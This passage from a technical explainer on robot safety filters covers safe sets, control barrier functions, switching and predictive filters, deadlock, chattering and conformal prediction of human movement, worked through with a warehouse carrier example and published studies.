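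The carrier and one worker need eight variables: four for the carrier's position, heading and speed, and four for the worker's position and velocity. If open floor surrounds them, only the worker's position relative to the carrier matters, so five variables are enough. If the opponent can also choose a new velocity for the worker at each moment, only three are needed. But the carrier must then allow for a worker who can reverse direction instantly, so it keeps a larger gap than it needs. Walls or a second worker add more variables.

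### Cheaper ways to find a safe set

Most practical methods produce only a safe set smaller than the kernel, or an estimate of the kernel. A smaller set leaves the robot less freedom of movement. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues used simpler methods to derive two elliptical safe sets, which cover only about 17% and 19% of the permitted states, according to their published figures.

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
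|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares programming | A proved safe set, if the model is right | Heavy computing in advance, and a model made of polynomials |
| Hand-designed safety index with fitted parameters | A safe set, once somebody has checked its whole edge | Gaps that may be much larger than necessary |
| Backup plan recomputed at each step | A way out at every step, if the model and the backup are right | Heavy computing while the robot moves |
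| Learned value function | None without further checks | Long training, and errors that are hard to find |

Sum-of-squares programming turns the search for a safe set into algebra. A sum of squares can't be negative, so writing $x^2-4x+5$ as $(x-2)^2+1$ proves that it is always positive. The engineer describes the set with a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown and writes the condition at the set's edge as a quantity that must never be negative. A solver then looks for coefficients that make this quantity a sum of squares. Finding them proves that the condition holds. If the solver fails, a safe set may still exist that needs a more complicated polynomial. For expressions of degree four, the solver handles a 28 × 28 table of numbers with six variables and a 703 × 703 table with 36, and the table grows much faster at higher degrees.

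A safety index is a simple formula that an engineer designs by hand, with a few parameters to fit. For the wall, the engineer might require $p\ge kv$ and look for a suitable $k$. Under full braking, the actual gap shrinks at the rate $v$ and the required gap at the rate $ka$. Braking can therefore maintain the condition at every speed up to 1.5 m/s only if $k$ is at least 1.5 s. The carrier must then keep a gap of 2.25 m at top speed, which is twice its braking distance, and 0.75 m at 0.5 m/s, which is six times its braking distance at that speed.

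An engineer who tested only at 0.5 m/s might choose $k=0.5$ s. This keeps a distance of 0.25 m at that speed, which is more than enough, but only 0.75 m at top speed, where the carrier needs 1.125 m. Replacing $v$ with $v^2$ in the formula and setting $k$ to 0.5 s²/m gives the exact limit, so the form of the index matters as much as its parameter. Kim calls such a formula a candidate until someone has shown that the robot's real motors and brakes can maintain it everywhere on the claimed set.

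A robot with backup plans doesn't need a map of the whole safe set. Before sending each command, the software simulates carrying it out and then making an emergency stop. If the simulated robot comes to rest without a violation, the software sends the command. Otherwise, the software carries out the backup plan it checked in the previous cycle. As long as the first plan works, the robot always has a tested backup plan.

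Suppose the carrier approaches the wall at 1 m/s and checks its distance every 0.1 s. It needs 0.7 m to stop, including the distance it travels while reacting. At 0.85 m, it can continue for another cycle, because it will still have 0.75 m left. At 0.75 m, another cycle would leave only 0.65 m, so it brakes and stops 5 cm from the wall.

This calculation assumes an exact model. If dust may weaken the brakes, the software has to check every possible outcome of the stop. A poor backup also makes the robot too cautious. A carrier whose only backup is to brake in a straight line will reject a command that would be safe if it could steer into a bay. A more flexible planner searches for a new way out in each cycle, but this takes longer. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues found that planning one second ahead recovered nearly the whole kernel but took orders of magnitude more computation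 during the run than their other methods. Planning only 0.1 s ahead produced a much smaller safe set.

For the carrier in front of a wall, the exact answer fits on one line, so there is no reason to approximate it. Learned value functions are more useful for robots with too many variables to solve on a grid. A neural network learns to estimate the score $V$ from solved examples or simulated runs, and can then do so quickly enough for the robot to use while moving.

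Derajić limits the damage from a network's errors. The score can never exceed the present margin, so Derajić calculates the margin directly and trains the network to estimate only how much to subtract. For the carrier, this is the braking distance. However wrong the network is, it can't label a position inside a known obstacle as safe. But if it estimated a braking distance of 0.4 m instead of 1.125 m, it would wrongly classify the carrier at 0.5 m and 1.5 m/s as safe. In simulations and in trials on ground and flying robots, Derajić's learned functions avoided collisions better than purely geometric and hand-designed methods did. One version handles 13 state variables.

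### A learned safe set on a four-legged robot

The gap-jumping experiment by Oh and colleagues uses a much more complex system, a Unitree Go2 robot with 36 state variables. They trained three neural networks together in simulation. One estimates the score, another controls the robot's escape manoeuvres, and the third acts as the opponent by pushing the robot's body with up to 30 N, about the weight of 3 kg. Training needed only a simulator that computes what happens next, not equations of motion. The networks first learned which states allow the robot to remain safely on the far side of the gap, then which states allow it to get there.

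Oh and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials for each version of the safety software, in which a trained opponent chose the pushes. A trial counted as safe if the robot's body never came too low, tilted too far or hit something hard with anything but its feet.

| What the software had to ensure | Stayed safe | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
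| Avoid failure and reach the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Avoid failure, reach the far side and remain safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The full specification made the robot far more useful without making it less safe. In simulated races using the same method, a car with the full specification completed 98.0% of races without a collision and averaged 9.6 successful overtakes per race. A car that only had to avoid collisions completed 98.2% without one and averaged 1.0 overtakes.

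But even the best version failed in 131 of the 1,000 jumping trials. The software whose only job was to avoid failure did so in just 85.6% of trials. With an exact score and a starting state inside the kernel, it would never have failed, so either the network's estimates were wrong or some trials began in states from which failure was unavoidable. Oh and colleagues prove their guarantee for exact scores and acknowledge that it doesn't automatically extend to learned ones. The best version's 86.9% success rate could also be too optimistic, because the trained opponent may have missed the worst pushes. The researchers show the real robot making the jump but give no success rate for it.

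### What the robot should fall back on

Emergency plans have to end in a state the robot can remain in. For a wheeled carrier on a level floor, this usually means standing still with the brakes on, which takes no further control.

A drone falls if its power goes off, and it can hover only until its battery runs out. The state should therefore include the remaining charge. Even with clear air around it, a drone with too little charge to reach a landing place has no safe way out, just like the carrier in front of the wall.

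Cutting the power would also make a walking robot fall, so its emergency stop has to work differently. An earlier version of Agility's humanoid, Digit, had a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and then cuts the power, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling.

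The humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner is Digit 5, the latest version, which Agility announced on 15 September 2026. The company says it responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted by Tangermann). Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. Earlier versions had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

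Sitting down makes sense as a fallback because a seated robot has less far to fall and should no longer need to balance. However, the robot must still balance while it lowers itself, and it makes this movement close to a person. If sitting down took 2 s, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m in that time, and someone coming round a corner may already be closer than that. Claims Journal doesn't give the movement's duration or failure rate. It reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but those hours are weak evidence about the new fallback if earlier models spent them behind barriers.

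When an excavator stops with a load hanging from its arm, the load may keep swinging, and a burst hose could drop it. Lowering the load before stopping is safer only if nobody is underneath, so the right fallback depends on where people are. If somebody walks under the load after the machine stops, neither holding it nor lowering it is safe. The better remedy is never to carry a load over ground that people can enter.

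Standing still isn't always safe, even for the carrier, because it may be blocking an escape route. Suppose the site requires it to clear the corridor within 30 s of a fire alarm. With people close by, it may have to move at only 0.2 m/s, so it can count on covering only 6 m in that time. It must therefore always be within 6 m of a bay where it can pull in, which means the bays can be at most 12 m apart. If a crowd leaves it no room to move, the only remaining option is to release its brakes by hand.

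## Correcting unsafe commands while the robot works

To keep a robot inside its safe set, a safety filter checks every command from the nominal controller before it reaches the motors. The nominal controller is the software that carries out the task, such as a route planner or a neural network, and it can issue a command that leads to a state with no safe way out. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and adjusts or replaces the rest.

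Every filter has a fallback, a manoeuvre such as braking that would keep the robot safe from its present state. The filter accepts a command only if the fallback would still work afterwards. Hsu and colleagues prove that, if the model of the robot is right and the fallback works when the run begins, it also works at every later step, whatever the nominal controller proposes. The robot may never need to use the fallback; for example, a carrier that always has room to brake can go a whole shift without an emergency stop.

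Because the proof doesn't depend on the nominal controller, engineers can replace the carrier's route planner without repeating the safety analysis. But the filter has no information about the task, so it can stop a delivery even when a safe route exists.

### Switching, adjusting and planning ahead

The Simplex design switches between two controllers. Engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on machines where failure would be dangerous, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the robot. When a decision module finds that the next command could be unsafe, a simpler high-assurance controller takes over until the robot has recovered. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the switching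 rule depends on how well engineers know the states from which the high-assurance controller can recover.

The switch must also happen early enough, because the robot keeps moving between checks. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a robot that can travel 0.05 m in one control period, so its decision module switches while the robot still has that much room. After a switch, the high-assurance controller keeps control for a minimum period, called the dwell time, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly.

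*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) shows that an otherwise sound safety filter can fail if it switches on too late. A simulated car drove at 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles, under a nominal controller that ignored them. When the filter acted only at the edge of the computed safe set, between 5 and 11 of every 100 runs were free of collisions, depending on the control period. When it acted one period earlier, assuming the worst possible command and disturbance during that period, the number rose to between 67 and 86.

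Borquez proves that the earlier switch guarantees safety, yet at least 14% of runs still failed. Borquez attributes these failures to the safe set, which was calculated as if the command could change continuously during the escape manoeuvre. The simulated car could change its command only every 0.1 to 0.4 s.

Switching from full speed to full braking also jolts a stack of plasterboard. A least-change filter instead selects the permitted command closest to the proposed one. If the planner's command is 1.2 m/s and the highest permitted speed is 0.9 m/s, the carrier drives at 0.9 m/s.

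Predictive filters look for a whole plan. In the version that Hsu and colleagues describe, the filter solves

$$\min_{\hat u_0,\ldots,\hat u_{H-1}}\ \|\hat u_0-u_{nom}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat x_k\notin\hat F\ \text{ for } k<H,\qquad \hat x_H\in\hat S .$$

Here $u_{nom}$ is the proposed command and $\hat u_0$ is the first command of the new plan. $\hat F$ contains the forbidden states, plus a margin for model errors. The plan must end in $\hat S$, a safe set slightly reduced for the same reason. The robot carries out only the first command and then plans again. If the solver finds no plan, the robot continues with the rest of the previous one.

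This approach can work in places the robot hasn't mapped yet. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that rejects any command that would leave it unable to stop within the floor it already knows is free. If the carrier comes to a corner and can see only 1 m of free floor, it may drive at no more than 1.23 m/s, allowing for its 0.2 s reaction time. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, not a worker who walks round the corner.

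| Design | Response to an unsafe command | What engineers must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | The backup controller takes over | A backup and the states it can recover from | Abrupt movements near the edge of the safe set |
| Least-change correction | The nearest permitted command replaces it | A function that describes the safe set | Sometimes no command qualifies |
| Predictive | The first step of the nearest safe plan replaces it | A model of the robot and a safe place to end | Heavy computing in every cycle |

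### Control barrier functions

Most least-change filters need a way to turn the safe set into a limit on commands, and a control barrier function provides one. It is a smooth function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose the robot moves according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ describes what happens without a command, such as coasting, and $g$ describes the effect of the command $u$. Then $h$ qualifies if, at every state that the guarantee covers, some command within the robot's physical limits satisfies

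$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is $\dot h$, the rate at which $h$ changes. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, and engineers often choose $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ with a positive constant $\gamma$. Well inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, $h$ must not fall, as Nagumo's theorem requires. Outside the set, where $h$ is negative, it must rise, so a robot pushed out by a disturbance moves back towards the set. If a robot always satisfies $\dot h\ge-\gamma h$, then $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a robot that starts in the set never leaves it.

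In each control cycle, the filter solves

$$\min_{u\in U}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{nom}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot f+\nabla h\cdot g\,u+\gamma h\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $U$ contains the commands that the motors and brakes can execute. This is a quadratic program, which means that the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear. Standard solvers are fast enough to solve small ones while the robot moves.

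With a single barrier constraint, and if the motor limits don't matter, no solver is necessary. Let $c$ be the left side of the constraint when $u=u_{nom}$, and let $a=(\nabla h\cdot g)^{\top}$ be the direction of command that raises $h$ fastest. The answer is

$$u^*=u_{nom}+\frac{\max(0,-c)}{\|a\|^2}\,a .$$

If $c$ is zero or more, the command already satisfies the constraint and passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough in the direction $a$ to satisfy it. For example, a robot that can drive in any direction receives a command to move forward at 1.2 m/s and sideways at 0.5 m/s. If the constraint permits only 0.6 m/s forward, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

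### A speed limit for the carrier

Suppose the carrier's command is its speed $v$ and it must stay 0.5 m from a stationary obstacle. Let $h$ be the distance left beyond that margin. Driving towards the obstacle reduces $h$ at the rate $v$, so the barrier condition is simply

$$v\le\gamma h .$$

The carrier can follow the formula only if it can brake hard enough, which the formula doesn't account for. When the carrier drives exactly at the limit, its speed changes at the rate $\gamma\dot h=-\gamma v$, so it has to decelerate at $\gamma v$. If its maximum deceleration is 1 m/s², it can do this at 1.5 m/s only if $\gamma$ is at most 1/1.5, or about 0.67 per second.

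With that value, the carrier starts slowing 2.25 m before the margin, twice the 1.125 m it needs to stop under full braking. It brakes fully only in the first instant, and by the time it has slowed to 0.75 m/s, it is using half the available braking. A carrier that kept its speed until it had to brake fully would reach the margin 2.25 s after passing the same starting point, ignoring its reaction time. Under the rule, the carrier is still 0.5 m short at that moment and comes within 10 cm of the margin only after 4.7 s.

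| $\gamma$ (per second) | Slowing starts before the margin | Braking required at 1.5 m/s | What happens with the carrier's brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4.5 m | 0.5 m/s² | It keeps the margin with braking to spare |
| 0.67 | 2.25 m | 1 m/s² | It just keeps the margin |
| 2 | 0.75 m | 3 m/s² | It hits the obstacle at 0.59 m/s |

The last row includes the 0.2 s reaction time. At $\gamma=0.67$, that delay shifts the braking 0.3 m closer to the obstacle, but the carrier still keeps its margin. At $\gamma=2$, the program returns a valid speed in every cycle, but the carrier can't slow down fast enough to follow it. On a dusty floor, where the carrier can brake at only 0.5 m/s², $\gamma$ has to drop from 0.67 to 0.33.

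### The safe set algorithm

Liu and Tomizuka use a related method, the safe set algorithm, as the fast controller in their two-planner arrangement. It relies on a safety index $\phi$, which has the opposite sign to $h$: positive values mean danger. The permitted commands are

$$U_S=\{u_R:\ \dot\phi\le-\eta\ \text{ whenever } \phi\ge 0\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. As long as $\phi$ is negative, the algorithm leaves every command alone. Once $\phi$ reaches zero, the command must make it fall at a rate of at least $\eta$.

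A barrier function, by contrast, starts limiting how fast the robot can approach the edge of the safe set from further away, and tightens the limit as the robot gets closer. The safe set algorithm gives the nominal controller more freedom but intervenes more suddenly. After a violation, the safe set algorithm brings the index back to zero within $\phi/\eta$ seconds if the robot can execute the commands, whereas a barrier condition with $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ may let the robot return ever more slowly without reaching the edge.

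For the two-jointed arm that hands over a workpiece, Liu and Tomizuka use

$$\phi=D-d^2-k\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the arm and the person's right hand, $\dot d$ is the rate at which it changes, and $D$ is larger than the square of the minimum distance. The index needs $\dot d$ because the arm's command is an acceleration. An acceleration doesn't change the distance at once, so an index made of distance alone would give the filter nothing to adjust. The filter also allows for the worst movement in the range it expects from the person. Among the permitted commands, it then picks the one closest to the proposal, and it weights the directions so that corrections do little damage to the task.

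The parameters have to suit the machine. If engineers used this index with a 0.5 m margin on the carrier, its weak brakes would require a $k$ of about 13.7. The carrier would then start braking 4.6 m from a wall, although it needs only 1.6 m to stop, including the margin.

Many industrial arms can't run the original algorithm as it stands, because they limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Liu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm*, adapted it to a FANUC arm with six joints that accepts a new position every 0.008 s. They made jerk the command and added the distance's acceleration to the index:

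$$\phi=d_{min}^2-d^2-\lambda_1\dot d-\lambda_2\ddot d .$$

In a simulation, the arm had to hold its position while someone used a mouse to move a simulated person towards it. With the new version, the closest distance was 0.446 m and the filter was active for 0.352 s. With the original algorithm, whose commands were cut off at the jerk limit, the closest distance was 0.360 m and the filter was active for 0.872 s. The new version's smoother motion was more useful than its extra distance, since both runs stayed far outside the required 0.05 m. The original kept hitting the jerk limit and moved the arm more aggressively.

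The two weights control how cautious the filter is. With $\lambda_2=6$, raising $\lambda_1$ from 6 to 8 increased the closest distance from 0.317 to 0.382 m and doubled the time the filter was active. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 8 instead reduced the closest distance to 0.284 m, because the simulated person was already slowing down and a higher $\lambda_2$ gives more weight to that.

The researchers also had the real arm pass a power drill to one person, whose hand they tracked with a depth camera. When the person raised the hand towards the arm, the arm backed away slightly for about two seconds and then completed the handover. After each correction the arm needed a new plan, because returning directly to the old path could have exceeded the jerk limit.

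These results come from one simulated movement and one volunteer. Liu and colleagues sampled states to test whether a suitable command always exists, so an unsampled state could still lack one. Their filter uses only the nearest pair of points on the arm and its surroundings, which would be a problem if people stood on both sides of the arm.

### Kim's critique of unverified guarantees

The theorem that barrier functions keep robots safe applies only if every state in the claimed set has a permitted command within the real limits of the motors and brakes. Kim objects to writing down a function that is positive away from obstacles, putting it into a quadratic program and citing the theorem without checking this condition. The carrier with $\gamma=2$ is an example of this practice.

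Kim describes a typical flawed argument. Researchers state their theory for robots in general, including heavy ones that coast. They choose a function based on the distance to an obstacle and conclude that the system is safe. But their experiments use a robot model that can stop instantly. Kim calls such a robot passively safe because it remains safe if it receives no command.

Kim's simulations show that these demonstrations prove little. Each test used 100 random layouts with ten round obstacles. With a barrier function, a robot that could set its speed directly never collided, and neither did a jointed arm modelled the same way. But a simple check that the next position was free worked equally well. When Kim gave the robot inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², it collided in 87% to 93% of runs using the same check.

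A barrier function designed for inertia did better, but only with cautious settings. Its two parameters play the same role as $\gamma$. At values of 1 or 2 per second, no run ended in a collision at any of the five top speeds. At 5 per second and a top speed of 3 m/s, 82% of runs ended in a collision, but the program lacked a solution in only 2% of them. A log without solver errors is therefore weak evidence that a filter works. Kim adds that the settings without collisions remain unproved, because a finite number of runs can't show that a filter will never fail.

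Kim recommends three checks:

- State the exact set of safe states, the operating conditions, and whether the claim holds at all times or only when the controller takes a reading.
- Call a function a candidate until somebody has verified it, and don't cite the theorem before then.
- Show that a permitted command exists everywhere under those conditions, within the robot's physical limits.

For the carrier with $\gamma=0.67$, an accurate claim would be that it stays at least 0.5 m from stationary obstacles at speeds up to 1.5 m/s, on a floor where its brakes achieve 1 m/s², provided it starts within the speed limit. The third check is easy here because the required braking, $\gamma v$, never exceeds 1 m/s². Kim objects to leaving this calculation out, but treating speed as the command is a reasonable simplification if somebody has done it.

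### When no command qualifies

The quadratic program can have no permitted command. *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) groups the causes into hardware limits, a badly designed function and badly chosen parameters. A person walking towards the carrier can also cause this. At 1.6 m/s, the person reduces $h$ even if the carrier stands still, so the condition becomes $v\le0.67h-1.6$. When $h$ is below 2.4 m, the right side is negative, so a carrier that can't reverse has no permitted command, even though stopping is the best thing it can do.

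Constraints that work separately can also conflict when combined. Suppose an obstacle ahead limits the carrier to 0.6 m/s while a forklift approaches from behind at 1.2 m/s, and the gap to the forklift exceeds the forklift's margin by 0.3 m. The barrier condition for the forklift requires the carrier to drive at 1 m/s or more. No speed satisfies both constraints, and checking each one alone would not have revealed the conflict.

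One remedy is to include the robot's momentum in $h$, as in the earlier wall example. Let the command be the carrier's acceleration $u$, and let $s$ be the distance beyond the margin. With the braking limit $b=1$ m/s², the function is

$$h=s-\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the room left after a full stop. While the carrier is moving, the barrier condition becomes $u\le b(\gamma h/v-1)$. Full braking satisfies this wherever $h$ is zero or more, so a permitted command always exists for a stationary obstacle. The parameter $\gamma$ now affects comfort more than safety. At 4 per second, the carrier starts slowing 1.5 m before the margin instead of 2.25 m, plus 0.3 m for its reaction time. More generally, as Hsu and colleagues point out, the score that reachability analysis computes for the largest safe set is itself a valid barrier function where it is smooth enough.

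For robots too complex for such a formula, Zhao and colleagues describe backup barrier functions, which rely on a simulated backup manoeuvre like the earlier emergency stop. The safe set consists of the states from which the backup succeeds, so the program has at least one solution, the backup itself.

Another option is to relax a constraint. Programs often combine a safety constraint with a requirement to make progress, and relaxing only the progress requirement preserves safety. Relaxing the safety constraint turns it into a penalty, so the solver can return a command that violates it. If the solver still returns nothing, the carrier facing a pedestrian should brake and stay stopped.

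### Deadlock

A filter can also satisfy its constraint at all times and still keep the robot from reaching its goal. For example, a robot that can drive in any direction may have a goal directly behind a wide pallet. The nominal controller commands the robot to drive straight ahead. At the pallet's safety margin, the least-change correction removes the forward part of the command, which is all of it, so the robot stops. Pushing the robot a little to one side doesn't help, because the controller steers it back towards the point on the margin nearest the goal.

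Engineers call this a deadlock or an undesired equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that filters can create stable undesired equilibria for many nominal controllers and parameter settings, even when the safe set has a simple convex shape. The robot can also get stuck repeating a loop. In a log, a deadlock appears as a proposed speed well above zero and an executed speed near zero, with the position unchanged and no violation. A loop appears as a repeated sequence of positions. An alarm triggered only by broken limits would miss both.

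Engineers can find the undesired equilibria before the robot goes to work by solving an algebraic equation. During operation, the usual remedy is a planner that looks further ahead and finds a way round the pallet. Liu and Tomizuka's slow planner does this, with a slightly larger margin than the fast controller's so that the fast controller won't reject the new route if people move as predicted. If no route exists, the carrier should report after a few seconds that it is stuck, instead of waiting until somebody notices.

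### Chattering

Chattering is rapid switching between letting the nominal controller act and overruling it. Switching filters are prone to it when the nominal controller keeps driving the robot towards the edge of the safe set. Liu and Tomizuka warn that their algorithm can oscillate when it runs in discrete steps. Chattering shakes the load, wears out the brakes and can break the limit the filter enforces.

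*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (2024) explains a less obvious cause. The filter checks the condition at each reading, but the command stays in force until the next reading. In some states, the command also has no immediate effect on $h$, and the filter then lets any command through.

The carrier's improved barrier function has this flaw when the carrier is standing still. Suppose it stands 1 cm before the margin, checks its state every 0.1 s and can accelerate as hard as it brakes. To keep the example simple, ignore its reaction time. The nominal controller asks for full acceleration throughout:

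1. At zero speed, acceleration doesn't change $h$ at that instant, so the filter passes the command. After 0.1 s, the carrier is moving at 0.1 m/s and has covered 5 mm.
2. Now $h$ is zero, and the filter orders full braking. The carrier stops exactly at the margin.
3. The speed is zero again, so the filter passes full acceleration again.
4. The carrier is now past the margin and brakes, but it stops 1 cm inside.

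The log would show a constant proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² and an executed acceleration that alternates between 1 and −1 m/s². A maintenance technician might mistake the alternation for a motor fault.

In this example, checking more often, every 0.01 s, reduces the overrun from 1 cm to 0.1 mm. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) derives an upper bound on the time between readings that keeps the robot safe, and combines several barrier functions to keep the filter active. To reduce chattering, switching designs can use a dwell time, and predictive designs can use a longer prediction horizon.

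Engineers can also design the nominal controller to avoid commands that would make the filter intervene. In an experiment that Hsu and colleagues cite, a car with such a controller swerved gently when a radio-controlled car edged towards it. This approach is less convenient, because the task software has to change whenever the filter does.

### Instability outside the constraint

The hardest fault to notice is one in which $h$ stays at a safe value while some other quantity grows without limit. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *When are safety filters safe?* with three state variables, the first of which must not become negative. Without a filter, the controller brought all three to steady values and never let the first become negative. When the filter was added, it intervened because the first variable was approaching zero faster than the barrier condition allowed. It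 kept that variable positive, but the third then grew without limit. Choi and colleagues conclude that the designer must not use the filter at all in this case.

They found a milder form of this problem in a simulated cart that balances a pole. The filter kept the pole within 60° of upright, but the cart kept drifting further away. A robot that balances on two wheels could likewise drift along a corridor without ever exceeding its tilt limit.

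To find this fault, engineers have to log every state variable and look for steady growth, including in variables that no constraint covers. Before using the filter, they can hold the constrained quantity steady in the model and check whether the rest of the system settles. If some permitted commands would stabilise it, the filter should choose among those instead of taking the nearest permitted command. Choi and colleagues did this for the cart. It worked with $\gamma=10$ but not with $\gamma=2$, because the pole responded too slowly at the lower value.

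Stopping the cart's drift requires a high $\gamma$, whereas the brakes in the carrier example required a low one. The theory for the cart assumes that the motor can supply any force the filter commands. For a real cart, there might be no value of $\gamma$ that is both high enough to stop the drift and low enough for the motor, so each machine would need Kim's third check to determine whether one exists.

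### Reducing excess caution

Filters also have to allow for errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. The usual method is to enlarge every obstacle by the largest possible error. If two stacks of board leave the carrier 15 cm of room on each side and the assumed error is 20 cm, the filter stops the carrier from passing between them, even if the actual position error there is 5 cm.

van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, makes the margin depend on how accurate the position estimate is at each place. The method also calculates how sensitive the safety condition is near the robot, instead of using one worst-case figure for the whole floor. When the robot stops making progress near a gap, a supervisor reduces the margin and lowers the speed limit at the same time. In simulation, this cut excess caution by up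 to 68.5% compared with a standard worst-case filter. The robot avoided collisions and got through narrow passages where it would otherwise have been stuck.

Part of the improvement comes from shrinking the margin to match the reported position error, which preserves the safety guarantee if that error is a true upper bound. But in van Dolderen's main example, this step alone did not open the passage. The supervisor also reduces the margin by ignoring the most extreme sensitivity values, which gives up the worst-case guarantee in the tightest places. The simulated robot could set its speed directly and all the obstacles stood still, so it was passively safe in Kim's sense. A loaded carrier would need a separate test that includes its braking distance.

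## Moving among people who are hard to predict

A safety filter can keep the carrier clear of a stationary pallet by measuring the distance to it. Near a worker, who may turn round, step back or stop to answer a phone, the filter also needs an assumption about where that person could go next. Engineers can assume the worst movement a person is capable of, forecast the most likely movement and add a margin for error, or model how the person will react to the robot.

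### Assuming the worst

A worker who can walk at 1.6 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 1.6 m after one second and within 3.2 m after two, which is far enough to cross a corridor 3 m wide. A planner that avoids everywhere the worker could reach in two seconds therefore treats the corridor as blocked, even if the worker is leaning against a wall reading a drawing.

In return, the carrier will be stationary at the moment of any contact, provided that nobody moves faster than assumed and the sensors detect everyone. The guarantee does not depend on data about how people usually walk.

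The robot has to make this assumption only for the time it needs to stop. An arm that stops in 0.2 s has to allow for a person walking 0.32 m. The carrier takes 1.7 s to stop from top speed, so it has to allow for 2.7 m. The assumption therefore works well for a light arm, but it forces the carrier to slow to a crawl or wait whenever it needs to pass a worker.

### Forecasting with a margin for error

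Most people keep walking the way they are going, and software can use their recent movement to forecast the next second or two. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, a robot arm placed an object on a person's left hand while avoiding where the right hand was forecast to be up to one second ahead.

A forecast that gives only one position can be dangerously wrong. *CRISP* (2026) shows a case in which the forecast for 0.4 s ahead put a person's wrist outside the robot's warning zone, but the real wrist entered it. The robot needs a margin around the forecast, and conformal prediction is a way to choose its size from past errors. For a forecast one second ahead in the carrier's corridor, an engineer would:

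1. Record $n$ people walking there and run the forecasting software on each recording.
2. Measure how far each person's real position was from the forecast.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Draw a circle of that radius around every new forecast.

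With 99 recordings and an acceptable miss rate of 5%, the radius is the 95th smallest error, and the next person will be inside the circle with a probability of at least 95%. If the radius is 0.45 m, the circle covers about a thirteenth of the area that the worst-case assumption would block.

*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) sets out the proof, which relies on counting. If the new error comes from the same conditions as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the chosen error. This holds for any forecasting method, though a poor one produces larger circles. But the new case must be exchangeable with the recordings, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how likely the data are.

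The 95% is also easy to overinterpret. It applies to one moment, so if the carrier checks ten future moments at 95% each, the person may stay inside all ten circles only half the time. Raising each to 99.5% restores 95% for the whole sequence, but the circles grow and the engineer needs at least 199 recordings. The figure is an average over people. If one worker in 20 turns into a doorway and the forecast misses every one of them, coverage is still 95%. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out that even when the person stays inside the circle, the robot may not be able to respond in time.

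### A test beside a robot arm

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to protect people working beside a robot arm. The software locates 13 joints of a person's body with cameras, forecasts where each will be over the next 0.4 s, and surrounds each forecast with a sphere. The arm makes a movement only if it could then stop without entering the space the person's body might occupy.

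On recordings of people moving, the spheres had a median volume of 0.09 m³. A worst-case model that let every joint move at 2.0 m/s, the faster speed in the standard, produced a volume of 0.69 m³, or 7.6 times as much.

The researchers calibrated the spheres to miss a joint once in 10,000 cases, but the spheres missed 1.6 times in 10,000. One likely reason is that the calibration data came from one person and the test data from another. Each forecast used 130 spheres, one for each of 13 joints at ten moments, and 1.3% of forecasts had at least one joint outside its sphere. A stricter setting that covered all 130 spheres together cut this to 0.05%, but it raised the median volume to 0.41 m³, which erased most of the reduction in volume.

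A failed forecast of a person's movement is harmless if the robot's arm is somewhere else. Thumm and colleagues therefore replayed the failed forecasts 265 billion times at random places around a simulated arm, and four of the replays ended in dangerous contact. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that the system would have at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, which is below the limit of one for performance level d.

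That result is barely within the limit. It assumes a person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour, and someone who spent twice as long there would probably push the figure over. The researchers also left out recordings in which a body part moved faster than 2.0 m/s, so the test didn't include the sudden movements that would most worry a cautious engineer. They note that the system has only one channel, which rules out certification on its own. When they tried it on a real arm, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't report the number of trials.

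### When people stop behaving as they did

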